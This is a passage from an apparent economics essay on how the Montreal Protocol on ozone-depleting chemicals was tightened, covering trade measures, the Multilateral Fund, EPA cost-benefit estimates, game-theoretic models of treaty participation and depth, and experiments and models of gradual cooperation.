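- The second covered products that contain the chemicals, such as refrigerators, from a list that the parties would draw up later.
- The third concerned products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as semiconductors. Here the parties agreed only to study whether restrictions were feasible. Experts later decided that they weren't, and the parties never adopted them.

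Without these measures, a Korean refrigerator maker that kept using CFCs could have undercut an American competitor in the American market if the American company had to use expensive substitutes. Reinstein told ADST that the purpose was to show countries like Korea that they would gain nothing commercially by staying out. A country outside the treaty would lose its export markets among the members, and if it made no CFCs, it would also lose its suppliers. The market outside the treaty shrank as more countries joined.

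World trade rules forbid discrimination between countries where the same conditions prevail, so the negotiators exempted any country outside the treaty that could prove it was taking equivalent action. Reinstein could recall only one country that did so, Colombia.

Article 4's trade measures were already in the 1987 text, so they can't by themselves explain why governments wanted tighter controls in 1990, but they did remove an objection. Each tightening forced members to rely more on costly substitutes. Without the trade measures, this would have widened the advantage of producers outside the treaty and given companies inside it a good reason to resist every new limit.

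Barrett and Reinstein both say that the parties never had to impose the trade restrictions. Barrett argues that the threat worked because other countries believed it. It was credible because the parties feared that production would move abroad, so restricting trade was in their own interest. This is plausible but hard to check, because a successful threat leaves little evidence. Korea stayed away from the Montreal negotiations and came to the ones in London, as the argument would predict, but money was also on offer in London, which could explain its attendance too.

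### What developing countries gained by joining

Developing countries had less to gain from the treaty and more reason to think it unfair. The skin cancer caused by ozone loss mainly affects light-skinned people. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's population had used more than 90% of the CFCs. Developing countries were being asked to give up refrigerators and air conditioning that they had only begun to buy, to solve a problem others had caused.

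The 1987 treaty gave developing countries a ten-year grace period, which a country lost early if its consumption per person exceeded a cap. Few of these countries had large CFC industries to convert, so Reinstein saw the issue as what they would build in the future. The grace period let them develop while richer countries worked out the replacements.

Extra time to comply was apparently not enough to persuade China, which remained outside the treaty in its early years. In 1990 the parties also offered money through the Multilateral Fund. Suppose switching a country's factories to substitutes costs an extra $10 million and brings it health benefits worth $2 million. The country would lose $8 million by joining, but would gain $2 million if the Fund paid the extra cost.

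In Barrett's view, the Fund and the trade measures worked best together. The payments ensured that developing countries that joined the treaty were no worse off than if it had never existed, while the trade restrictions made them worse off if they stayed out. Paying these countries' costs also made the restrictions easier to defend as fair. In *Montreal Protocol at 30*, Birmpili (2018), who then headed the Ozone Secretariat, puts the Fund's total contribution since 1991 at more than $3.8 billion.

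### Would the United States have acted alone?

Science, substitutes, trade and money could all have led to tighter controls through the treaty. But if governments would have made the same cuts without it, the treaty only recorded what they had already decided. The best-known evidence for that view is EPA's estimate of what the treaty was worth to the United States. Barrett used the estimate in his book *Environment and Statecraft*, and Sunstein took it from Barrett. Dollar amounts are in billions of 1985 dollars, and the last two columns show how much of the ozone layer would be lost.

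| | Benefits to the US | Costs to the US | Ozone loss by 2050 | Ozone loss by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No controls | – | – | 15.7% | 50% |
| US alone makes the 1987 cuts | 1,373 | 21 | 10.4% | 49% |
| Countries join the treaty | 3,575 | 21 | 1.9% | 1.2% |

Acting alone, the United States would have gained about 65 times what it spent. In the earlier two-country example of free-riding, a cut cost the country making it 3 and brought it only 2. For the United States, a cut would have cost 21 and brought 1,373, so it had no incentive to leave the work to others. Sunstein concludes that the ozone problem was not a standard prisoner's dilemma, the name for situations like the two-country example.

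The estimated benefits depend heavily on how much weight the analysis gives to the distant future. Most of their dollar value comes from avoided skin cancer deaths, which EPA counted for everyone born before 2075. A dollar of benefit a century from now is worth about 14 cents today at a discount rate of 2% a year, and about a tenth of a cent at 7%. The economist Stephen DeCanio writes that officials in the Reagan administration chose to treat generations equally, and that given this choice, any reasonable comparison of costs and benefits overwhelmingly favoured regulation.

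Sunstein also assembles a rough worldwide estimate from a 1997 Canadian study. Through 2060, the estimated benefits are about $1.1 trillion and the costs $235 billion, or roughly five to one. The treaty still looks like a very good bargain, though a much less extraordinary one.

Officials paid attention to this kind of analysis. The 1988 document came after the signing, but a draft of Senate testimony by Claussen (1987), *Statement of Eileen Claussen*, shows that EPA had prepared a preliminary version by May 1987. The same month, a White House paper, the Domestic Policy Council's *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), called the costs of inaction "potentially enormous". The administration was divided. The budget office was sceptical of strict controls and EPA favoured them, and one senior participant described a study by the President's economic advisers as a major break. A commenter on Sunstein's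 article argues, in *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy*, that national totals are a poor guide to what governments will do. That is a fair warning in general, but in this case the low expected cost had also weakened industry's opposition, and the Senate had voted 80 to 2 for aggressive action.

American action alone would mostly have delayed the damage to the ozone layer. The world would still have lost 49% of the layer by 2100, instead of 50%, because other countries' use of ozone-depleting chemicals was growing. Their participation was worth a further $2.2 trillion to the United States, far more than the few billion dollars that all donors have paid into the Multilateral Fund.

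They also don't explain the tightening. By EPA's estimate, the 1987 treaty would hold ozone loss in 2100 to 1.2%, and the strictest option EPA examined would hold it to about 1%, so going further was worth very little. But EPA had not taken into account the trends report, which showed ozone disappearing faster than the models predicted. The cost-benefit analysis explains why the United States wanted a treaty in 1987, but the new science is needed to explain why anyone wanted a stricter one in 1990.

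### Voluntary cuts or new technology

Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, tested whether countries other than the United States were also serving their own interests. They found that cuts in CFC emissions in the late 1980s fitted a model in which each country does what is best for itself given what the others do. Richer countries made larger cuts, almost in proportion to national income, as one would expect if governments, like households, buy more of a good, in this case ozone protection, when they can afford it.

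Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, objected that many of the emission figures were estimates that filled gaps in the record, and that they showed bigger cuts than countries had reported to UNEP. This could undermine the main result, because if someone estimates a country's missing emissions from its income, the estimated cuts will follow income whatever the country actually did. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that policymakers at the time had only these figures. That is a reasonable defence of using them to represent what governments believed about one another. It is less convincing for a government's own cuts, since the government should have had better data on those than an outside database provided.

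Other tests have given mixed results. Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why cooperate?*, studied decisions to ratify the treaty and rejected free-riding as an explanation. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared expected emissions with and without cooperation and concluded that the treaty had a real effect.

Even if Murdoch and Sandler are right, their result covers only the early cuts. Sunstein points out that countries may have made some of those cuts because they expected a treaty. A government that would voluntarily cut CFC use by a third might never consider eliminating it, so the result is weak evidence about the phase-out.

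Parson credits the 1987 limit with starting a wave of innovation that made the later limits cheap, as does Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, in his book *Ozone Diplomacy*. People who worked on the treaty tend to agree. Birmpili writes that in the 1980s alternatives either did not exist or seemed too costly or unfeasible, and that the treaty gave industry the signal to invest. Reinstein draws the same conclusion from how quickly governments moved from a 50% cut to a full phase-out.

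This account explains why the cost of further cuts fell so quickly, which Murdoch and Sandler's model is not meant to explain. It is less convincing for the years before 1987. American companies had made significant progress on substitutes by 1986, and some Europeans suspected that this was why the US government wanted strict controls. The treaty most likely contributed by promising a large international market, which gave companies a reason to move from research to investment. The treaty and the trends report came only six months apart, so it is impossible to say how much of this investment would have followed the report without the treaty.

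### Was a stronger treaty available in 1987?

The United States first asked for a 95% cut in CFCs. Other countries, including Canada, New Zealand, Finland and Norway, also wanted strict controls. The European Community, led on this issue by France, Italy and the United Kingdom, preferred a freeze and a policy of "wait and learn". Jehn lists Japan and the Soviet Union among the other large producers that opposed regulation. The Soviet Union particularly wanted to keep halons in its military aircraft, an interest the United States shared. The 50% cut was a compromise between the American and European positions, with some support from the models of the time.

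The two sides also disagreed about what to limit. The Europeans wanted to limit only production. They exported about 40% of what they made, so they could have met a production limit by cutting exports while still supplying their own customers. The United States wanted to limit consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. Over dinner, Reinstein and a friend from the European Commission decided that the only way to reach agreement was to limit both. Neither man's instructions allowed him to propose this, so they asked a Swedish negotiator to do it. EPA still wanted a harder line, but Reinstein pushed the compromise through over its objections.

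The same countries would therefore probably not have agreed to a much stronger treaty. A smaller group might have, but the treaty could take effect only after ratification by states with two-thirds of world consumption. European emissions had overtaken American ones, so a treaty without the European Community, Japan and the Soviet Union would have had great difficulty reaching that share. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the compromise treaty on the first day, and 37 countries had signed by July 1988.

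EPA's projections suggest that, over a century, wide membership mattered far more than deep cuts. A freeze on CFCs, roughly what the Europeans wanted, would have held ozone loss in 2100 to about 8% if most countries took part. If the United States had made the full 50% cut alone, the loss would have been 49%.

If governments had waited instead of signing a treaty in 1987, they might have agreed to a phase-out as their first step in 1990, when the cause of the ozone hole was clear. They would have lost less than two years of the freeze and none of the cuts, which had not yet begun. But a new treaty would have needed ratification, and the 1987 text took nearly twice as long to enter into force as the London adjustment did. Governments would also have had no technical panel with more than a year's work behind it, and ICI would have had less reason to spend the years before 1990 developing substitutes.

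## Participation against depth in models of self-enforcing treaties

A much stricter ozone treaty in 1987 would probably have had fewer members. Economists see a trade-off between participation and depth. The more a treaty requires of each member, the fewer states will join it or stay in it. No court or police force can make a state join, so a treaty lasts only if its members prefer to keep it. Economists call such a treaty a self-enforcing agreement if no outsider would prefer to join it. Barrett (1994) studied two models of these agreements in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*. In both, treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource.

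### Why stable treaties are small

The simplest version of the argument is in Barrett (1995), in *The economics of international agreements*, a report for FAO, the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Several identical countries share a resource such as the air, and each decides how much pollution to cut, or abate. Every unit of abatement is worth b to every country, wherever it takes place. But a country that abates q units bears the whole cost itself, and that cost is q²/2, so each extra unit costs more than the last. If Q is the world's total abatement, a country's payoff is

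bQ − q²/2.

A country acting alone abates until the next unit costs as much as it is worth to that country. If a country has abated q units, the next one costs q and is worth b, so the country stops at q = b. Treaty members also count the benefits to one another. With k members, a unit is worth kb to the group, so each member abates kb. With 20 members, each would abate 20b instead of b.

The treaty is stable if it passes two tests:

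- No member would gain by leaving.
- No outsider would gain by joining.

A country considering leaving has to account for how the others will react. When one of k members leaves, a unit of abatement is worth less to the smaller group, so each remaining member cuts its abatement from kb to (k − 1)b. This is the only punishment in the model, and it is credible because cutting back is then best for the remaining members.

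In a treaty of three, each member abates 3b at a cost of 4.5b². A member that leaves abates only b, at a cost of 0.5b², and saves 4b². Its own abatement falls by 2b and its two former partners each cut theirs by b, so the world's total falls by 4b and the leaver loses 4b² in benefits. It gains nothing by leaving, and Barrett assumes that a country indifferent between leaving and staying belongs to the treaty. In a treaty of four, a member that leaves saves 7.5b² and loses only 6b², so a fourth country won't join. Larger treaties are even less stable, because the saving from leaving grows with the square of the membership, while the lost benefit grows only in proportion to it.

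The FAO report gives an example with ten countries. Without a treaty, each gets a payoff of 3,800. With a three-member treaty, the members get 4,600 each and the seven outsiders get 6,200 each, so everyone gains, but the outsiders gain most. The total payoff rises from 38,000 to 57,200. Full cooperation would raise it to 200,000, so the treaty achieves about 12% of the possible gain.

The number three depends on the formulas used for costs and benefits. With other formulas, Barrett finds stable treaties with no members, with two, or with every country in the world. But when many countries are involved, the large treaties are stable only if full cooperation would be hardly better than no cooperation.

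In the model in Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), each country either cooperates or doesn't. Suppose 200 countries can each take an action that costs the country 50 and is worth 1 to every country. If all of them act, each gains 150. They couldn't hold the group together by threatening to stop if anyone left, because nobody would believe the threat. If one country left, the other 199 would still gain 149 each by carrying on, and nothing by stopping.

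Now suppose the action costs each country 199.5. If all 200 countries act, each gains only 0.5. If one leaves, the others would lose 0.5 each by continuing, so their threat to stop is credible. Every country stays in, but the treaty is hardly worth having. Near-universal membership is therefore weak evidence that a treaty achieves much.

### The case for modest targets

In Barrett's model, treaty members always do what is best for the group as a whole. Finus (2004), in *Modesty Pays*, asked what would happen if they aimed lower. Finus and Maus (2008), in *Modesty May Pay!*, extended the idea and also concluded that modest targets can attract more members and make a treaty more successful, although they can't achieve the best possible outcome.

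Suppose a treaty requires each member to abate only a share α of the joint optimum, so that q = αkb. If a member leaves, the others reset their abatement to α(k − 1)b. With N countries in the world, the payoffs are:

- Staying: b² × [αk² + N − k − α²k²/2]
- Leaving: b² × [α(k − 1)² + N − k + 1/2]

Subtracting one from the other, N cancels out. Staying pays when

α(2k − 1) − 1/2 − α²k²/2 ≥ 0.

The first term mostly reflects the abatement that the world loses when a member leaves. The last term is the cost of the member's own abatement. Halving α halves the first term but divides the last by four, so the cost of membership falls faster than the benefit of staying. This is why a more modest treaty can keep more members.

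The table gives the largest stable membership for several values of α in a world of 20 countries. Payoffs are in units of b².

| Share α | Members | Each member abates | World total | Added by the treaty | Member's payoff | Outsider's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 0 | – | 20b | 0 | – | 19.5 |
| 1 | 3 | 3b | 26b | 6b | 21.5 | 25.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 3b | 32b | 12b | 27.5 | 31.5 |
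| 0.25 | 14 | 3.5b | 55b | 35b | 48.9 | 54.5 |
| 0.18 | 20 | 3.6b | 72b | 52b | 65.5 | – |
| 0.1 | 20 | 2b | 40b | 20b | 38 | – |

Lowering α from 1 to 0.25 increases the abatement that the treaty adds almost sixfold. Each member also abates slightly more, 3.5b instead of 3b. The treaty is modest only compared with the joint optimum, which grows with the number of members. Fourteen countries acting fully in their joint interest would abate 14b each, and no treaty of this kind could hold them to that. So participation and depth do conflict for any given group of members, but a treaty with a modest formula can still attract more members, and get more abatement from each, than an ambitious one.

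Lowering α helps only until every country has joined. At α = 0.18 all 20 countries are members, so lowering α further attracts nobody and reduces abatement. At 0.05 each member abates b, the same as it would without a treaty. For the payoff used here, Finus likewise finds that members should lower α until no more countries can be brought in. The best treaty in the table achieves only 72b of abatement, while full cooperation would achieve 400b.

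It also matters whether an ambitious treaty already exists. If three countries are abating 3b each, an outsider gets 25.5b² by free-riding and will join a milder treaty only if it would get more. At α = 0.79 a treaty of four would be stable, but each member would get only about 23.7b², so the fourth country stays out. Finus calculates that α has to fall to about 0.65 before outsiders would join, at which point five countries get roughly 26b² each. Small concessions to reluctant states may therefore achieve nothing.

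Finus finds that when a treaty already exists, members and newcomers will move to a milder one only if this reduces emissions and makes everyone better off. This isn't guaranteed when countries start with no treaty. In principle, they could settle for a modest treaty that achieves less than the ambitious one, although Finus thinks this is unlikely, and it doesn't happen with the payoffs in the example. This gives limited support to the criticism that weak starts do damage. A weak first agreement could crowd out a better one, but in these models the better one usually has very few members.

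### Tightening the modest treaty

Strengthening a treaty reduces total abatement if the stricter rule drives out enough members. In the same example, suppose 14 countries have joined at α = 0.25 and then decide to adopt the full joint optimum, α = 1. Each would have to abate 14b instead of 3.5b, so members leave until only three remain, and the world's total abatement falls from 55b to 26b. A smaller increase, to α = 0.5, leaves six members and lowers total abatement from 55b to 32b.

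The result is very different if abatement becomes cheaper. Suppose a new technology halves the cost, from q²/2 to q²/4. Abatement doubles to 2b for countries acting alone and, at the same α of 0.25, to 7b for each of the 14 members. All payoffs also double, so any country that preferred to stay in the treaty still does. The treaty keeps its 14 members and now adds 70b of abatement instead of 35b.

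A requirement of 7b each can therefore succeed or fail depending on when the members adopt it. At the old cost, each of the 14 members would have gained 11.5b² by leaving, but at the new cost each does slightly better by staying.

New evidence of harm has a similar effect. If scientists discover that each unit of abatement is worth twice as much as governments had thought, b doubles, the same 14 countries stay in, and each abates twice as much. Ozone negotiators had both kinds of news before the London meeting in 1990. In this model, a treaty can become much stricter under those conditions without losing members.

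If costs and benefits haven't changed, members can try to hold a stricter treaty together by penalising outsiders, as the ozone treaty did with its trade measures. The penalty has to be at least as large as the gain from leaving. To keep all 20 countries in, it would have to be:

- 3.25b² per outsider at α = 0.25, where each member abates 5b
- 31b² at α = 0.5, where each abates 10b
- 161.5b² at α = 1, where each abates 20b

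Quadrupling the duty makes the necessary penalty about 50 times as large. At α = 1, the penalty is more than eight times a country's payoff without a treaty. A trade restriction strong enough to protect a mild first agreement could therefore be far too weak for the agreement governments hope to reach later.

Cheaper abatement can make the penalty unnecessary. Getting all 20 countries to abate 5b each requires a penalty of 3.25b² at the original abatement cost and none at half that cost.

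Paying members to stay would work as well as penalising those that leave, but someone has to provide the money. If all countries were identical, the members would only be paying themselves. The ozone treaty's Multilateral Fund could work because rich countries had more to gain and more money to spend. Finus points out that even then, each donor would like the other donors to pay.

Governments can therefore raise a treaty's requirements as abatement gets cheaper, or as evidence of harm grows, and expect members to stay. If neither has changed and they want members to sacrifice more, they need penalties or payments that grow much faster than the requirements.

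### What a good compliance record proves

Governments that have started with a weak treaty may cite nearly universal compliance as a sign that members are ready for stricter obligations. Political scientists and lawyers debated this reasoning in the 1990s, and *International Law and International Relations* (Simmons and Steinberg 2007) reprints two of the main articles.

In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states tend to keep their agreements, and that when states break them, it is often not because they have decided that doing so is in their interest. Downs (1998), in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation*, calls this the managerial view. On this view, a state may fail to comply because the treaty is ambiguous or because its government lacks the means to carry it out, so the best response is to clarify the rule or help the government rather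 than punish it. Chayes and Chayes also thought that a treaty needs only an acceptable level of compliance, which depends on what the treaty is meant to protect.

In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom accepted that states generally comply with treaties and make little use of enforcement. But they argued that compliance is often high because states write treaties that require little more than they would have done anyway. They said self-interest and enforcement matter much more when a treaty requires a real sacrifice.

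In the 20-country example, we could not infer from perfect compliance with a duty to abate b whether the same countries would accept 5b. So when a treaty starts weak, years of good compliance with mild duties are poor evidence that members will obey strict ones. A better test is whether members are taking burdensome steps that similar countries outside the treaty are not taking.

Downs later looked for this pattern in a set of environmental treaties and found a correlation of 0.74 between depth and the amount of enforcement, where 1 is a perfect match. He also presents evidence that organisations such as the European Union and the World Trade Organization added enforcement as their cooperation deepened. We would expect both findings if deeper duties need stronger penalties. He notes that a state that can save $20 million by breaking a rule needs a bigger deterrent than one that can save $2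 million. But the correlation can't show that enforcement made the deeper treaties possible, because states already committed to deep cooperation may also be more willing to accept penalties.

Downs also challenges theorists whose position is close to the optimistic view of weak starts. They argue that enforcement provisions do harm by discouraging states from joining and creating an adversarial atmosphere, and that treaty members become more willing to cooperate as they deliberate and share information. Downs uses data from 21 environmental agreements to question whether this process reliably leads to deeper cooperation. His case studies suggest that changes in relative prices matter more, which fits the result that tightening is much easier when abatement gets cheaper.

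Barrett thinks both sides failed to distinguish joining a treaty from obeying it. Chayes and Chayes considered only whether states obey treaties they have joined, and Downs and his colleagues treated joining and obeying as one problem. International law has a norm that states should keep their agreements, but no norm requires them to enter into any. Barrett therefore assumed that every state always obeys any treaty it belongs to, and found that deep cooperation among many countries could still fail because states can stay out.

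When a treaty is tightened, a government that takes its legal duties very seriously can still refuse to ratify the amendment, or withdraw after giving proper notice. Even if Chayes and Chayes are right about why states break rules, a stricter rule may lose members that have never broken one. Their advice is most useful for members that want to comply but can't, such as the developing countries that may lack the money to meet their next ozone targets. Punishing those countries would do little to help.

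### Different duties for different members

Reluctant states can also weaken a treaty if every member has to follow the same rule, because a state that wants a mild rule may get it applied to everyone. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom made this argument in a 1998 article, and recommended that treaties start with a small group of committed states and admit others later. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, illustrates it with 11 countries ranked from the one that wants the strictest limit to the one that wants the loosest. If all of them vote on a single limit, they adopt the one preferred by the sixth country, which is in the middle. If only the first five join, the third country is in the middle, so they adopt a stricter limit.

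Gilligan replies that treaties don't have to give everyone the same duty. In his model, one country proposes a separate limit for each of the others. In his example with five countries, four would pollute 1 unit each without a treaty and the fifth would pollute 2, for a total of 6. The table compares a treaty that includes everyone with one that leaves out the fifth country.

| | All five in the treaty | Fifth country left out |
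|---|---|---|
| Proposing country pollutes | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Three other low polluters, each | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Fifth country | 1.34 | 2.00 |
| World total | 2.18 | 3.47 |

Bringing in the most reluctant country on easy terms makes the treaty stronger. The others benefit from its cut from 2 to 1.34, so they are willing to make deeper cuts in return.

But the fifth country is better off when the other four have a treaty without it than when it joins them. It can't free-ride this way in Gilligan's model, because if any invited country refuses, there is no treaty and bargaining continues. He acknowledges this limitation, since real treaties can usually enter into force without every relevant state. He shows that a reluctant member need not weaken everyone else's duties, but he doesn't solve Barrett's problem that the reluctant country may prefer to stay outside.

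Separate duties can still help governments tighten a treaty. Governments can apply a stricter limit first to the members that can afford it and give others more time, as the ozone treaty did with its later dates for developing countries. But Thompson and Verdier point out in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that tailoring the terms takes many more negotiations, while offering every state the same terms wastes incentives on states that would have accepted less.

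The trade-off may also be weaker after the first agreement. In *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, Chacha and Nussipov argue that large groups of states make shallower first trade agreements because their members want different things, but expect no such effect in follow-up agreements. This is encouraging for the strategy, but trade is an easier case than pollution because countries can limit free-riding by denying lower tariffs to states outside an agreement.

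### Limits of the models

In Barrett's model, countries are identical and each would rather be an outsider than a member, so it is hard to say which three would form the treaty. Real countries differ, and he notes that the question is easier to answer when some gain more than others from joining, as the United States expected to from the ozone treaty.

The models' results also depend heavily on how the remaining members react when a country leaves. At α = 0.25, a country that leaves the 14-member treaty saves 5.625b² in costs but loses 5.75b² in benefits, so it slightly prefers to stay, but only because the other 13 would abate less after it left. If they kept abating 3.5b each, the country would lose only 2.5b² in benefits and would leave. Without such a reaction or some other penalty, a treaty could not get any country to abate more than b. Real treaties often fix their limits in a schedule,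 as the ozone treaty does, and one country's departure doesn't automatically loosen the limits for the rest. Trade measures and payments are therefore probably more important in practice than the 20-country example suggests.

Countries in these models know the costs and benefits from the start, so they have no reason to begin cautiously and revise the rule after learning more, as governments did with the ozone limits. The example can describe what happens after costs fall, but it can't show whether the treaty made them fall by encouraging companies to invest. More recent work includes investment directly. For example, *On International Cooperation* (Harstad 2024) analyses a game in which countries both emit and invest in green technology over time.

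Finally, countries in the example decide only once whether to join, and they take α as given. But once 14 countries have joined at α = 0.25, they have a strong reason to raise it. Each gets a payoff of 48.9b², and would get 104b² if all of them moved to the joint optimum and nobody left. Governments considering whether to join can foresee this. If they expect the members to raise α later, they have to decide whether they want to belong to the stricter treaty as well as the modest one.

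## How expected tightening changes behaviour beforehand

Governments that expect a modest treaty to become stricter can prepare in helpful or harmful ways. One government may build clean power plants early because it will need them. Another may put off emissions cuts it could easily make, because a country that still pollutes heavily can ask for easier terms in the next round of talks. Economists have modelled both reactions, and in some models a series of small steps achieves cooperation that one large step can't. In others, a treaty that leaves the hard bargaining for later can be worse than no treaty at all.

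### Small steps when trust is low

In 1960 Thomas Schelling suggested that parties who don't trust each other should divide a large commitment into small ones, each conditional on the one before. Gallier and Sturm (2020), in *The Ratchet Effect in Social Dilemmas*, explain that this lets each party find out how cooperative the others are while risking only a little.

Small steps can help even when each side knows exactly what the other wants. In the earlier two-country example, a country that makes a cut gives up 3, and the cut brings each country 2. If the cut is permanent, like demolishing a factory, and both countries are supposed to make all of it at once, neither will. Each gains 1 by holding back, and the other, having already cut, has nothing left to withhold as punishment.

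The two countries could instead each make half the cut, then half of what remains, and so on. A country that cheats on the first step saves 0.5, but the other country then stops cutting, so the cheater loses the remaining steps, which were worth 0.5 to it. Cheating therefore gains it nothing, at this step or any later one. If each country values next year's payoffs at 90% of this year's, the first step can be about 44% of the total, and each later step has to be about 56% as large as the one before.

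Expected tightening gives countries a reason to take the early steps, but only while there are more steps to come. If both countries know which step is the last, each will cheat on it, and then neither has a reason to take the step before. Ben Lockwood and Jonathan Thomas modelled permanent contributions of this kind in *Gradualism and Irreversibility* (2002). They found that cooperation builds up gradually but never reaches the best possible level when costs and benefits change smoothly. In *Dynamic Voluntary Contribution to a Public Project* (2000), Leslie Marx and Steven Matthews found that a group can sometimes complete a project over many rounds that its members would not pay for in one.

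In papers published in 1999 and 2002, Joel Watson found that two sides who are each free to end a relationship can sustain cooperation by starting small and raising the stakes. For example, country A might gain 1 from exchanging the whole cut if B keeps its word and lose 1 if B cheats. If A thinks there is only a 40% chance that B will keep its word, exchanging the whole cut at once has an expected payoff of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so A refuses. If they try a tenth of the cut first, A loses only 0.1 when B cheats and still gains 1 in total when B is honest, so the expected payoff rises to 0.4 − 0.06 = 0.34.

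This calculation assumes that a dishonest B cheats straight away. B could instead make the first tenth of the cut honestly and cheat on the other nine-tenths, which would gain it far more. A sudden jump from a mild duty to a severe one gives such a country a reason to delay cheating.

### Raising the stakes in a laboratory

In July 2010, economists tested gradual increases in an experiment at Renmin University of China in Beijing. They put 256 people into 64 groups of four. In each round, every participant received 20 points and chose whether to give a fixed number of them, the stake, to the group. If all four gave, each got back twice the stake. If anyone held back, those who had given lost their stake.

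At a stake of 14, a participant who gives ends the round with 34 points if all three others also give, and with 6 if any of them doesn't. A participant who gives nothing is certain to end with 20. Giving is therefore worthwhile only if there is at least a 50% chance that all three others will give.

The main comparison covered 54 groups, which all faced the same stake from the seventh round onwards. (The top stake was 12 rather than 14 in two of the 18 sessions.)

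| | Stake in rounds 1 to 6 | Stake in rounds 7 to 12 | Groups | Success in round 7 | Success in round 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High throughout | 14 | 14 | 18 | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Low, then a jump | 2 | 14 | 18 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Gradual increase | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 | 14 | 18 | 66.7% | 61.1% |

The other ten groups faced high stakes throughout but received a larger payment for attending, so the economists could check whether participants gave more simply because they had more money. Only 30% of these groups succeeded in round 7.

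Most of the difference came from the first round. More than 90% of participants gave at the low stake, compared with about 60% at the high stake. Because success needs all four people to give, about two in three groups succeed when the rate of giving is 90%, but only about one in eight when it is 60%. Groups that failed rarely recovered. After the jump from 2 to 14, giving fell by about 15 percentage points, but the success rate fell by about 40, because a group that had been succeeding would fail if even one nervous member stopped giving.

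After round 12, the economists mixed everyone into new groups. People who had experienced the gradual increase were more likely than the others to give at first (86.1% compared with 73.9%), but the difference had disappeared by the next round. The trust they had built in their old groups didn't last when they were grouped with people who had learned something else.

The experiment is good evidence that small steps build confidence, but it differs from an environmental treaty in two ways. Nobody could free-ride, because one person holding back removed everyone's gain. Participants also knew only the current stake, so they could not act on the expectation that it would rise. James Andreoni and Larry Samuelson (2006) ran a two-round experiment in which participants could gain at their partner's expense. They too found it best to put the larger stakes in the second round, but cooperation in high-stakes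 rounds was low.

### Investing before the next negotiation

Countries can also lose by preparing early. If a country invests in clean technology before a negotiation, the others may ask it to make larger cuts because it can now do so more cheaply. This is the hold-up problem, in which a party invests too little because others can take part of the gain when terms are renegotiated. *Climate Contracts* (Harstad, 2012) models this problem for treaties that limit emissions but leave investment to each government. In the basic version, countries are identical, all take part, and all keep to the agreed limits.

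Suppose one of ten countries pays for wind farms that supply 10 units of energy. If its emission limit is already fixed, it can use all 10. But if the ten countries set their limits afterwards, they bargain until each can use the same amount of energy. The country with the wind farms gets a lower emission limit, so in effect it pays for all 10 units but keeps only 1, and each of the other countries gets 1.

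A longer agreement reduces the problem because less of the equipment's value is left when talks resume. Harstad gives a formula for this. If k is the price of a unit of clean capacity, q is the share that survives until the next negotiation, δ is the weight that countries give to payoffs at that time and n is the number of countries, then

- the true cost of a unit to the world, after subtracting its remaining value, is (1 − δq)k
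- the cost to the country that builds it is (1 − δq/n)k.

If a unit of capacity costs 100, ten countries take part, and wear and discounting together reduce the unit's value by 10% a year, it is still worth 59 after five years, but the investing country can expect to keep only 5.9 of that. With five-year agreements, the country therefore invests as if the unit's net cost were about 94 (100 minus 5.9), when it is really 41 (100 minus 59). After 20 years the unit is worth only 12, which leaves much less to bargain over.

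Harstad finds that countries can be worse off with a series of short agreements than with none. They expect the next negotiation to reduce emissions anyway, so preparing seems less urgent and they may invest less than they would without any talks. This is most likely when there are many countries and the technology is expensive and long-lasting. Countries would do better to rule out short agreements in advance, but once they have decided how much to invest, they all gain by negotiating.

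As evidence that the problem is real, Harstad cites a 2008 *New York Times* report that leaders seeking concessions said countries such as Denmark had a built-in advantage because they already used more renewable energy. The report shows that countries make this argument in negotiations, but not that Denmark or any other country invested less because of it.

Long agreements have a drawback too, because nobody knows what the right limits will be in several decades. The best agreement is therefore shorter when the future is more uncertain. Harstad (2010), in *Incomplete Contracts in Dynamic Games*, suggests keeping a strict long-term agreement in force and renegotiating it as conditions change. If talks fail, the strict limits still apply, so a country that hasn't invested needs a deal badly and bargains from a weak position. Every country invests to avoid this. Governments would repeatedly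 promise deep cuts and then relax them, which would look like bad faith but be efficient in the model.

The ozone treaty's existing schedule of cuts would have stayed in force even if talks on a new limit had failed, so a company planning a factory for CFC substitutes could count on at least those cuts.

### Polluting to improve a bargaining position

Beccherle and Tirole (2010), in *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements*, studied two regions that choose their own policies now and know that they will negotiate a binding treaty later. They identified three reasons for a region to pollute more while it waits:

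- If it stays dirty, the other region would suffer more from a breakdown in talks and will concede more to avoid one. They call this brinkmanship.
- It has to plan for the chance that talks fail. In that case it would pollute more anyway, so early investment in cleaner equipment is worth less.
- If damage grows faster as pollution rises, extra pollution from one region pushes the other to cut its own.

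A region can gain from brinkmanship before a later deal. Suppose the deal would be worth 100 in total to regions A and B, and each would get 40 if talks failed. They split the gain of 20 equally, so each ends up with 50. If A builds dirty plants before the talks, B would get only 20 from a breakdown, while A would still get 40. The total value of a deal also falls to 94, because cleaning up later costs more. The gain from a deal is now 34, and splitting it equally leaves A with 57 and B with 37. A is 7 better off and B is 13 worse off, a combined loss of 6.

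In this model too, delayed negotiation can lead to higher emissions than no negotiation. A government can strengthen its negotiating position by issuing permits now for emissions in future years, because the companies that hold them will then resist a strict limit. Beccherle and Tirole recommend that if countries can't yet agree on an ambitious treaty, they should at least limit such permits. A weak first agreement could therefore be useful even without limiting emissions, if it stopped members from making the next agreement harder to reach.

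### When good performance raises the next target

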